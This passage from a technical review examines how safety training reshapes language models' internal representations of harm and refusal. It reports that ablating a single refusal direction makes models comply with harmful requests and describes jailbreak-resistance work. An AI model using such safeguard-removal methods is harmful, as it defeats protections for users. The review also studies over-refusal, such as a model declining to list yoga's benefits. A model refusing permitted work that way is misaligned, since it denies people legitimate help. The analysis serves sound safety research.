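| DPO | 99.6 | 11.8 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.9 | 5.0 | 98.5 |

The SFT model's rates of 99.8% for null and 51.6% for the instructed symbol add up to more than 100%, so they must come from different situations. Presumably the scoring shows the model the correct output so far and asks for the next symbol, so in the second column the model is continuing an answer that already complies with the unsafe request. To continue correctly, it has to use the string and operations in that request, which the SFT model could still do about half the time.

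For the last column, Jain and colleagues replaced an operation with a synonym that the models had learned in earlier training but that did not appear in safety training. They compare this to translating a harmful request into another language. All three models then carried out the instruction almost perfectly, so the ability was still in their weights. But inputs disguised this way had internal states like those of safe inputs, so the result doesn't show that the states of undisguised unsafe inputs stayed distinct.

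SFT trained the model to give the same output, null, for every unsafe input. DPO and unlearning also trained it against the many specific answers it had been instructed to give, and in this experiment they suppressed more of the original behaviour than SFT did.

Jain and colleagues checked parts of this account on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using short prompts that pair an action with an object. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat versions. In Llama-2, they also found that the weight changes wrote mostly to directions the original matrices didn't use, and that the states of unsafe prompts had moved further outside their original range than those of safe prompts. But Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training alone, so the researchers compared the chat model with the pretrained one, and the differences combine the effects of learning to follow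 instructions and learning to refuse. The 62% figure comes from the small models.

### Raising the share of safety data

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used real language and varied the amount of safety data. They suspected that repetitive refusals distort a model's residual stream and make it refuse harmless requests. To check how repetitive safety data is, they took about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets and a comparison set.

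| Source of answers | Word entropy | Distinct two-token sequences | Distinct three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Tülu 3, safety examples | 10.05 | 10.3% | 31.2% |
| Tülu 3, other examples | 12.05 | 20.5% | 71.6% |

Entropy is higher when an answer draws more evenly on a larger vocabulary. If the unit is bits, 9.18 corresponds to about 580 equally common tokens and 12.05 to about 4,200. The safety answers are less varied on every measure, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the dataset. Liu and colleagues' abstract uses WildJailbreak's entropy and two-token figure to represent safety data in general, but across the three datasets the entropy averages about 10.1 and the two-token figure about 10.1%. The safety answers also vary in wording, with common phrases including "it's important to" and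 "I'm sorry, but", so this is a looser case of many-to-one training than the null symbol.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sets of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data. To compare the resulting models, they developed a method called FlowLens. It takes the residual-stream vector of each prompt's last token at every layer, stacks the vectors from all prompts and layers as rows of one matrix, and subtracts the average row. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on.

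Liu and colleagues estimated that the data occupies 2.98 dimensions, so they used the third component. Their alignment score is the absolute cosine similarity between a model's third component and that of the model trained without safety data. They measured false refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Share of safety data | Alignment score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
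| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 81% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 86% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 92% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

The two measures correlate at about −0.94. But the share of safety data affects both, and anything else that changed steadily with that share would also correlate with false refusals.

The 63% refusal rate in the first row is hard to explain, because fine-tuning without safety data is unlikely to teach a model to refuse most harmless questions. The model may have learned to refuse from its pretraining text, or the scoring may have counted a small model's poor answers as refusals. In another experiment, a model trained on the full Tülu 3 mixture, roughly a tenth of which is safety data, scored 0.51 on XSTest, where higher is better. If that is the share of harmless prompts it answered, it refused 49%,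 fewer than the model with no safety data. The rise in refusals within the table may still be real, but the absolute rates are doubtful.

### A rotated direction is not a lost one

Liu and colleagues interpret the falling score as a geometric collapse. A cosine of 0.75 means the third component has turned about 41 degrees. But rotating all of a model's hidden states together could produce the same score without changing any distance between prompts, the effective rank, or how well a newly trained linear probe works.

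Individual components can also change direction for trivial reasons. If the data varies almost equally along the third and fourth components, a small change in the data can swap or mix them. Liu and colleagues cite Weyl's theorem to argue that FlowLens is stable, but that theorem limits how much the variances can change, not the directions. A limit on the directions also requires a clear gap between neighbouring variances. In their practical check, removing question marks barely affected the results, but the check covered the first component rather than the third.

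Pooling all the layers makes the score even harder to interpret. In one model, the average length of the residual-stream vector grew from about 9 in the first layer to 942 in the last. Much of the variation in the pooled matrix is therefore between layers, and the main components reflect how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. Safety training could alter this progression without affecting the differences between the representations of burglary and forgery.

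The alignment score does show, however, that safety data reorganised the residual stream more than other kinds of data did. Models trained on other kinds of data scored above 0.98 against a shared reference, while a model trained only on safety data scored 0.84. It remains unclear whether safety data also made harmful prompts more alike. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training spreads harmful prompts further apart, because their distance from the average prompt grows with depth. But the vectors themselves also grow with depth, so the growing distance doesn't establish spreading, just as the alignment score doesn't establish collapse.

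### A remedy with an unclear sign

Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by adding a second term, the Variance Concentration Loss (VCL), to ordinary SFT. For a batch of residual-stream vectors with singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, they define it as

L_VCL = −(σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (σ_1² + … + σ_d²),

where d is the number of dimensions and k is small, with 2 to 4 working well. The fraction is the share of variance in the top k directions.

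With VCL, Llama-3.2-1B's XSTest score rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and its scores on two other tests of over-refusal rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and from 0.76 to 0.87. The model also did better on all four safety benchmarks, while its MMLU score stayed at 0.42. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the XSTest score rose from 0.56 to 0.89 and the MMLU score fell from 0.66 to 0.65.

These are large gains, but it is unclear what produced them. In the abstract, Liu and colleagues say VCL penalises excessive concentration of variance, but the formula gives a lower loss when variance is more concentrated. With k = 2, four equal singular values give a loss of −0.5, while the values 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give almost −1. Training lowers the loss, so it would favour the second, far more concentrated set. Elsewhere in the paper, they do describe the aim as encouraging variance to concentrate in a few directions.

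If training used the formula as printed, it rewarded concentration and over-refusal fell, which is the opposite of what the paper's explanation predicts. If the minus sign is a mistake, the results fit the explanation better. Running the experiment with both signs and reporting the effective rank of harmful prompts each time would resolve this. Without that comparison, VCL is good evidence that a constraint on the residual stream can reduce over-refusal, but weak evidence that lost dimensions cause over-refusal.

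### What whole pipelines do to geometry

Studies of complete post-training pipelines show little sign of a general collapse. For example, Tülu 3.1's effective rank, a measure of how many directions its representations use, rose under DPO and fell only in the RL stage. Li and colleagues explain the rise by rewriting the DPO loss as a contrastive loss, which trains a model to separate a good example from a bad one. Earlier work on images had linked contrastive losses to representations that use more directions. Li and colleagues link the fall under RL to less varied solutions to maths problems, but describe their findings as mainly correlational.

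Tülu 3's published SFT mixture contains about 939,000 examples, more than 100,000 of them for safety. If Tülu 3.1 used the same mixture, its overall effective rank rose despite that much safety data. But Li and colleagues report one figure for each checkpoint, not separate figures for harmful and harmless prompts.

Weights changed even less. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared weight matrices before and after post-training in 12 training pipelines, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine between each matrix's ordered lists of singular values from before and after training was at least 0.9999 on average in every case. The largest values dominate this measure, so it can miss changes in the smaller ones. A stricter measure is the biggest change in any singular value, as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value. This averaged as much as 8.6% after the heaviest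 SFT, but no more than about 0.03% after RL or DPO that followed SFT. The stable rank, a measure of how many strong directions a matrix has, never changed by more than about 3%.

Such stability is weak evidence about whether particular inputs have become more alike. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and training swaps these two factors. The singular values are still 10 and 0.1. But if the vectors for burglary and forgery differ only in the first coordinate, the gap between them after this layer is a hundred times smaller than before training.

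Qi and colleagues found that the useful changes were mostly this kind of rearrangement. They split each weight change into three parts: one that only rescales existing singular values, one that remixes the original input and output directions, and one that reads from or writes to directions outside the original set. Removing the rescaling part lowered maths scores by at most 4.3 percentage points in 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had clearly helped. The exception was a small model, trained to imitate a much larger one, whose score fell by 20.3 points.

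The part of the change outside the original set of directions typically made up 26% to 56% of its squared size. Jain and colleagues' safety training worked largely through directions outside that set. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that other kinds of post-training use them too, though their tests covered mainly mathematics and did not include refusals.

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to increase or reduce two behaviours, repeating itself and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). For each behaviour, they used a classifier to select a few dozen informative MLP units and found the small set of directions in which those units' activity mainly varied. They then compared these directions before and after training on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

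The overlap averaged 0.745 after SFT, with a typical angle of 25 degrees, and 0.939 after DPO, with an angle of about 8 degrees. When DPO followed SFT, the directions stayed far from the original ones. DPO may have moved the directions less partly because it changed behaviour less. In the sycophancy experiments, SFT models trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.89 on the first of two behaviour measures, and those trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.44. The corresponding DPO models scored 0.37 and 0.34.

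Wang and colleagues also tested whether the original directions still separated examples of a behaviour from counterexamples. After SFT, the original directions kept between 81% and 97% of the separating power of the new ones. A turn of 25 degrees therefore weakened the distinction only a little, at least for these two behaviours. This is a good reason not to treat Liu and colleagues' 41-degree turn as a loss by itself.

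### How the findings can all be true

After safety training, a model can use more directions overall but fewer for harmful prompts. Suppose that 90% of the prompts in a sample are harmless and the rest harmful, and that before training the hidden states for both groups vary equally along the same ten directions. After training, those for harmless prompts vary equally along twelve directions, and those for harmful prompts vary along only one of those twelve. If each group's total variance and average stay the same, the effective rank rises from 10 to about 11.5 for the whole sample but falls from 10 to 1 for the harmful prompts.

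This would reconcile Li and colleagues' rising rank with the dominant direction that Jain and colleagues found among unsafe inputs. Nearly constant singular values in the weights don't conflict with either result, because the same matrix can affect different inputs very differently. Liu and colleagues' score and Wang and colleagues' overlaps measure where directions point, and directions can change with or without narrowing. The results are compatible partly because none of them measures how well a real language model distinguishes kinds of harm before and after it learns a stock refusal.

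The closest measurement on harmful prompts comes from weakening safety rather than adding it. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked ordinary instruction examples by how much they were likely to weaken a model's safety, then fine-tuned two Llama models and a Qwen model on either the 1,000 most damaging or the 1,000 least damaging examples. Fine-tuning on the most damaging examples produced hidden states with a higher effective rank on harmful instructions, and the difference grew with depth. Losing safety therefore went together with more varied states for harmful requests, as one would expect if safety training had narrowed them. But a model that starts to comply also has to prepare different answers to different requests, which could raise the rank even if safety training had not narrowed the states.

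### A more decisive test

A better experiment would start with a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training, and train three copies of it. Two would train on the same harmful prompts, one learning a stock refusal and the other a safe answer specific to each prompt. The third would train for just as long on harmless examples, to show how much hidden states change without safety training. Researchers would compare the first two copies at similar levels of safety, since a model that has barely learned to refuse might keep its distinctions between prompts for that reason alone.

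The test prompts should be new to the model and cover several kinds of harm, with similar wording across kinds so that a probe can't tell them apart by style. Each harmful prompt should also have a harmless counterpart. Researchers would record the residual stream at every layer, both while the model reads the request and just before it answers. If states converge only just before the answer, the model may just be preparing the same words. The case for representational collapse would be much stronger if states already converged at the words that describe the harmful act, and did so more after training on stock refusals than after training on specific answers.

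Several measures would help to distinguish narrowing, where representations become more alike, from rotation, where the same distinctions are encoded in different directions. Researchers could compare the distances between kinds of harm with the distances within each kind, before and after safety training, and compute effective rank separately for harmful and harmless prompts. They could also test two probes on the safety-trained model, one trained on the original model and one newly trained. The distinction has moved if only the new probe succeeds, and has probably gone if both fail at every layer, even when the new probe is more flexible. A sorting task that doesn't trigger refusals would then show whether the model can still use whatever remains.

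Li and colleagues estimate that measures such as effective rank need about 10,000 samples, but AdvBench has only 520 harmful prompts. With the average subtracted, 520 prompts can't give an effective rank above 519, however many dimensions the model uses. Smaller sets can still support a fair comparison if every copy of the model receives the same prompts, but distances and probes are probably safer measures.

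## Refusal directions and the kinds of harm a model can tell apart

The best-known finding about refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the paper found a single direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model refuses, regardless of the kind of harm. Later work mostly contradicts the idea that these models don't distinguish between harms such as burglary and forgery, but it leaves open whether safety training weakened some distinctions.

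### A direction made from two averages

Chat models add a few fixed tokens after a user's request to mark where the answer should begin. Arditi and colleagues recorded the hidden states h(x) at these tokens for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average of h(x) over harmful x) − (average of h(x) over harmless x).

This gives one vector for each layer and token position. The researchers kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

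Adding the refusal direction r to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, with little change to their other abilities.

The models had no chance to learn anything in between, so they must already have had the abilities behind those answers. In the terms of the earlier table, those abilities were merely unexpressed. The answers also fitted the requests. To write about burglary when asked about burglary, and about forgery when asked about forgery, a model must represent the difference somewhere in its hidden states. But that difference may survive mainly at the tokens of the request, while the states just before the answer become similar.

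### Why one direction need not mean one idea

Subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector, however varied the requests are. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for topic and one for harm, and that harmless requests average (0, 0). The burglary prompt's state is (2, 3) and the forgery prompt's is (−2, 3). The average harmful state is then (0, 3), so r, the difference between the averages, is also (0, 3). Adding r makes any request look harmful. Setting the harm coordinate to zero leaves burglary at (2, 0) and forgery at (−2, 0), as far apart as before. In this example, a single direction controls refusal, but the model can still distinguish the two crimes.

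The direction isn't unique either. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for vectors that control refusal, instead of computing averages. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. Each region is a cone, made up of all vectors of the form

r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. They found such cones with up to five dimensions.

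Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because a change along one in an early layer may alter another in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected when one of the others is removed, and found several. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but not that the model has five concepts of harm. The search selected directions for how well they controlled refusal and ignored what the requests were about, so each of the five basis vectors could respond identically to burglary and to forgery.

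### Eleven reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 types of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned harm or policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Others concerned requests that were too vague, that needed abilities the model lacks, or that treated it as human. For each type, they computed a direction from 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

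In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal directions are geometrically distinct. But much of the variation comes from comparing harm with other reasons for refusing, as a selection of their cosines shows.

| | Hate speech | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
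|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Incomplete request | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Treats the model as human | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The directions for hate speech and crime are only about 24 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.91. The gap is larger than sampling error, since directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.99. But the two directions are much closer than is typical (cosines of 0.4 to 0.6), so they are weaker evidence that the model keeps different harms apart.

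The high cosines also don't show that the model confuses different harms, because a strong signal shared by all harmful requests can raise the cosines too. Most of these directions are measured from the same harmless average, so they all include whatever separates harmful requests in general from harmless ones. In the two-coordinate example, the directions for burglary and forgery have a cosine of 0.38. If safety training raises the harm coordinate of both from 3 to 10, the cosine rises to 0.92, although the two states are still 4 apart.

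The directions also partly reflect the reason for a refusal rather than its topic. Joad and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to keep their subject but ask for something the model cannot do. Amplifying the direction computed from the rewritten prompts raised refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting did not shift refusals toward the intended reason. If directions mostly reflect reasons, hate speech and crime should have similar directions, because the model refuses both as harmful.

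### One control with many features behind it

The 11 directions had such similar effects on behaviour that Joad and colleagues compare them to a single control knob. Amplifying any one of them strongly enough made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests in a test set and 93% of the harmless ones.

At that strength, however, the model refuses almost everything, so there is little room for differences between the directions. At 30% of that strength, the directions for vague requests, impossible requests and requests that treat the model as human led Gemma to refuse 38% to 40% of harmless prompts. The directions for crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics led it to refuse 60% to 66%, and the direction for unqualified advice led it to refuse 82%. The directions therefore differ more in their effects than the main result suggests, though those for three of the main kinds of harm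 have about the same effect.

The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. When Joad and colleagues amplified the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals in a sample of 25 cited its inability to do something. When they amplified the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. Llama-3-8B followed this pattern less closely.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the directions have in common. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, which here had 16,384 entries. For each type of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. In one middle layer of Gemma, 893 features appeared in all 11 lists.

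That overlap may be inflated. A sparse autoencoder activates few features at a time, and the measurements came from a single token position in each prompt, so many of the 1,000 places in each list may have gone to features that hardly distinguished the two groups. Ties among those features could fill every list with the same entries. The much shorter lists of top-ranked features are more informative. Some of these features responded to harmful content in general. Others were specialised, according to labels that GPT-4 wrote from the prompts that activated them most. One was for harassment and ridicule, and another was for questions about how to commit a crime.

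These specialised features were active at the token just before the answer, where they are least useful if the model is about to give the same refusal anyway. If the labels are right, Gemma's states had not fully converged even at that token.

### Judging a request and refusing it

A model might represent harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse. To test this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer. They looked especially at mistakes, such as harmful requests a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused.

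Zhao and colleagues found that a model's hidden states at the end of a request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to wrongly comply or refuse. Just before the answer, the states clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a harmfulness direction computed from the earlier position was only about 0.1.

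Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues instead asked models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model would normally answer "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the refusal direction generally left that answer unchanged, but adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", apparently by changing the model's judgement of the request.

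The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is also a typical word for refusing. Under the summary post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a commenter objected that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question. The researchers agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level by making refusal words more likely. An example about building a bomb supports this. Adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", though the model had presumably not decided that bombs are harmless. Making negative words more likely would explain both answers, so the test doesn't establish that the refusal direction leaves judgements of harm unchanged.

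Two other findings support the separation. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal signal of harm, which fits the broken connection that Guo and colleagues found in a model that had stopped refusing. The signal also helped detect attacks. A detector based on Qwen2's hidden states was right on 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get a harmful answer from the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

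Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied from one kind of harm to another, whereas refusal directions were more consistent. One would expect this if a model first represents how a request is harmful and then maps many kinds of harm to the same response. In that case, measurements taken only just before the answer would make the model's representations of harm look more alike than they are.

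### Subtracting harm in general

Different harmfulness directions could still represent the same concept of harm and differ only in topic, such as burglary or forgery. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harm from topic, using 11 categories of harm and three models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each category they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that matched in topic and form but not in intent. One pair asked for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. The category's vector v_c is the average difference between the harmful and harmless members of its pairs, measured at the last token of the request. A further set of pairs, drawn about evenly from all categories, gave a vector for harm in general, v_g. Park and colleagues then removed from each category vector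 the part that pointed along v_g:

residual_c = v_c − (v_c · u) u, where u = v_g / ‖v_g‖.

In the two-coordinate example, the general vector is (0, 3), so the residual is (2, 0) for burglary and (−2, 0) for forgery. If such residuals contained only topic information, adding them to the representation of a harmless request should not make the request seem harmful.

Park and colleagues added the residuals to about 100 harmless requests and asked each model Zhao and colleagues' question about harm. In all three models, the residuals for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content had the largest effects. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the rest had little effect. The ordering of the 11 categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and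 0.89 between Llama and Qwen.

They also tested whether the same residuals caused refusals. The ranking of categories was less consistent across models for refusals, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80. Within each model, categories that made requests seem more harmful usually also caused more refusals, with large exceptions. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, yet the model refused only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and led to refusals in 7.1% of cases.

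So Qwen retained differences between these kinds of harm and also responded to them differently, which a probe alone could not have shown. However, adding a vector shows only that a model can respond to it, and these vectors may have been larger than any that arise naturally. The refusal count also relied on a short list of phrases such as "I cannot", so it would have missed refusals worded differently.

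Some of the variation between categories comes from subtracting the general vector. Because that vector is roughly the average of the category vectors, the residuals add up to roughly zero. To the extent that the model responds linearly, if some residuals push it toward detecting harm, others must tend to push it away. The weak effect of the fraud residual therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks a specific representation of what makes fraud harmful.

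The agreement between models is harder to explain as a result of the arithmetic, but it could partly reflect the prompts. One hate prompt asked for a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman, and its harmless partner asked for a post celebrating the group's contributions. These two prompts differ in hostility as well as harm, whereas the cannabis and tomato prompts are equally neutral in tone. The hostile tone may explain why the residual for hate is so effective in all three models.

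Park and colleagues also added each residual at a single layer, where it was perpendicular to the general harm vector by design, and measured the hidden states in later layers. In most cases, the residuals moved those states toward general harm, and did so more than random perpendicular vectors did. The later layers apparently turn a specific sign of harm into a general one, which complicates any attempt to isolate a concept by subtraction. This would let a model keep detailed distinctions in its middle layers while relying on a common signal to refuse.

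### What a trained model cannot reveal about its past

These experiments all used models that had already had safety training, so they show that many distinctions remain but don't rule out that the training weakened them.

The closest before-and-after comparison is an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace used 39 checkpoints, from the start of pretraining to the final chat model. For each of seven kinds of harm, they computed a direction from the average harmless state to the average harmful one. The seven directions never merged. Those for violence, non-violent crime and financial crime stayed close to the direction for harm in general, while the one for privacy violations stayed furthest from it.

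The one notable change when supervised fine-tuning began was that the directions for privacy violations and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the one for general harm. Either narrowing or a stronger shared signal of harm could produce this change. In the two-coordinate example, raising the harm coordinate from 3 to 10 raises the cosine between burglary and general harm from 0.83 to 0.98 without bringing burglary any closer to forgery. Fine-tuning also taught Olmo much besides refusal, and any of it could have moved these directions.

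Maruyama and Pace have published the average states for each checkpoint, so other researchers can check whether the averages for different harms also moved closer together. They would still need the states for individual prompts to learn whether the categories became harder to separate, because two groups can overlap even when their averages are far apart.

The study also shows how easily probe results can mislead. Maruyama and Pace tested how well each direction separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were already about 0.9 or higher near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary cut these early scores to between about 0.6 and 0.8, because the directions had depended on particular words. A before-and-after comparison based on such cues could easily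 miss a real loss, since a model can still represent the words "credit card" after losing a subtler representation of fraud.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model's refusal direction works less well on its fine-tuned versions than their own refusal directions do.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* included Gemma-2-9B and a much smaller Qwen model in its comparison. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the change through the published checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The base model rarely refused, and removing the refusal direction computed from it had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, and its refusal direction stayed almost the same through the later stages of training. Fine-tuning thus seems to connect harm to refusal early on, but neither study measured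 whether the model became worse at telling one harm from another.

### Do repeated openings narrow refusal?

Labunets also tested a cause of narrow refusal that is directly relevant to many-to-one targets. In the toy case, training on responses with the same first word shifted hidden states in nearly the same direction. Different openings shift them in different directions, so training on varied refusals should spread the change over more directions.

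To check this, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The questions were always the same, but the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. Labunets compared the resulting models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions, and measured the stable rank of their hidden states after subtracting the average harmless state. With singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, of which σ_1 is the largest, this is

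stable rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1².

Stable rank equals 1 when all the variation lies along one direction. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers. They also made removing a single direction less effective at disabling refusal.

This is some of the most direct evidence that uniform targets narrow a model's internal states, but the narrowing may not involve the model's understanding of the questions. Labunets drew the refusals from a prepared list without matching them to each question's topic, so the targets were varied but not many-to-many. The extra directions may therefore encode which opening comes next rather than any difference between the questions.

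A low stable rank doesn't show that states have merged, and neither does the dominant direction in Jain and colleagues' small models. Another version of the experiment could include several kinds of harm and compare refusal openings that match the kind of harm with openings chosen at random. This could show whether content-specific refusals preserve distinctions that merely varied refusals do not.

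### Building more than one way to refuse

Varied wording is an indirect way to make refusal less dependent on one direction. Coalson and Hong (2026) propose a more direct method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, aiming for a model that still refuses when one refusal mechanism fails. Their training repeatedly disables the model's existing refusal mechanisms and teaches it to refuse without them, which forces it to develop new ones. A separate part of the training keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

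Coalson and Hong tested five models against six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. On average, 1.6% of the attacks succeeded, and success rates were 90% to 97% lower than for the original models. The trained models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the training data included 200 prompts from XSTest, which was also one of the over-refusal tests. They also found several refusal directions in the trained models that worked independently, and the jailbreaks could not suppress all of them at once.

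The training targets were mostly refusals that the models themselves had produced, so a model can learn several mechanisms that lead to much the same output. But each new mechanism was trained on the same 5,000 harmful prompts, which covered many topics. The mechanisms are therefore more likely to be general backups that each respond to any kind of harm than to be specific to topics such as burglary or forgery.

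## Refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Some safety-trained models refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, much as they refuse to explain how to kill a person. Training may have made a model's representations of the two questions too similar to distinguish, in which case over-refusal would be a symptom of representational collapse. The model may also still represent the difference and refuse anyway.

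### Four explanations for the same refusal

If safety training has given the two questions the same internal representation, no later layer can treat them differently. Under three rival explanations, the model still represents them differently. It may have learned to refuse any question containing a word like "kill". It may rate the Python question as slightly risky and the harmful one as very risky, but have too low a threshold for refusing. Or its training may have included too few borderline questions for it to learn when not to refuse.

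The rival explanations are closely related, as a small example shows. Each prompt is described by two numbers, k for a violent word and i for harmful intent. A question about killing a person is (1, 1), one about killing a Python process is (1, 0), and a request for a cake recipe is (0, 0). If a linear classifier learns when to refuse from only the person and cake prompts, word and intent always occur together in its training data, so nothing favours one over the other. The boundary with the widest margin is k + i = 1, and the Python question lies exactly on it. Adding that question as a harmless example moves the boundary to i = ½, and the word stops mattering. So a lack of borderline examples can produce the shortcut of relying on the word even when intent is available to the classifier, and a small shift in the threshold then decides whether the model refuses the Python question.

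If a linear probe classifies the Python question correctly but the model refuses it, the model still represents the distinction but doesn't use it. If every probe fails, the distinction is probably lost. The probe's training data must include borderline examples, because a probe trained only on requests about murder and requests for cake recipes would also learn the boundary k + i = 1, and could not classify the Python question confidently for the same reason.

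### OR-Bench

XSTest's 250 safe prompts became too easy for many newer models, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harder ones for *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral 8x7B write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. *OR-Bench* contains 80,000 safe prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts.

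Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89), as we would expect if the models differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of the hard safe prompts fell from 57% to 13% over successive versions, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Other models improved without such an obvious drop in refusals of harmful prompts. For example, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard safe prompts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44%.

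Some of the hard prompts may deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their checks are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that could be about 1,400 prompts, which is more than the hard set contains. Choosing prompts that models refuse would tend to select these harmful ones.

### A region between harmless and harmful

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest apparent evidence of a lost distinction. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on the last token's hidden state did well at separating 100 harmful prompts that the models refused from 100 harmless ones that they answered. But the probes also labelled as harmful 100 OR-Bench prompts that the models had wrongly refused. In two-dimensional plots, these over-refused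 prompts lay between the other two groups and overlapped the harmful one.

The design can't show that the models lost the distinction, because the probes' training data included no harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes may also have learned to detect a coming refusal instead of harm, since the models refused every harmful training prompt and answered every harmless one. In that case, the probes would label all over-refused prompts harmful, regardless of how the model represented their content. This is a serious possibility because Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that hidden states just before the answer mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

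The remedy, MOSR, trains the model to move its representations of harmful exchanges away from their original values. It gives each harmful example i in a batch the weight

w_i = softmax( −cos(h_i, h̄) / T ),

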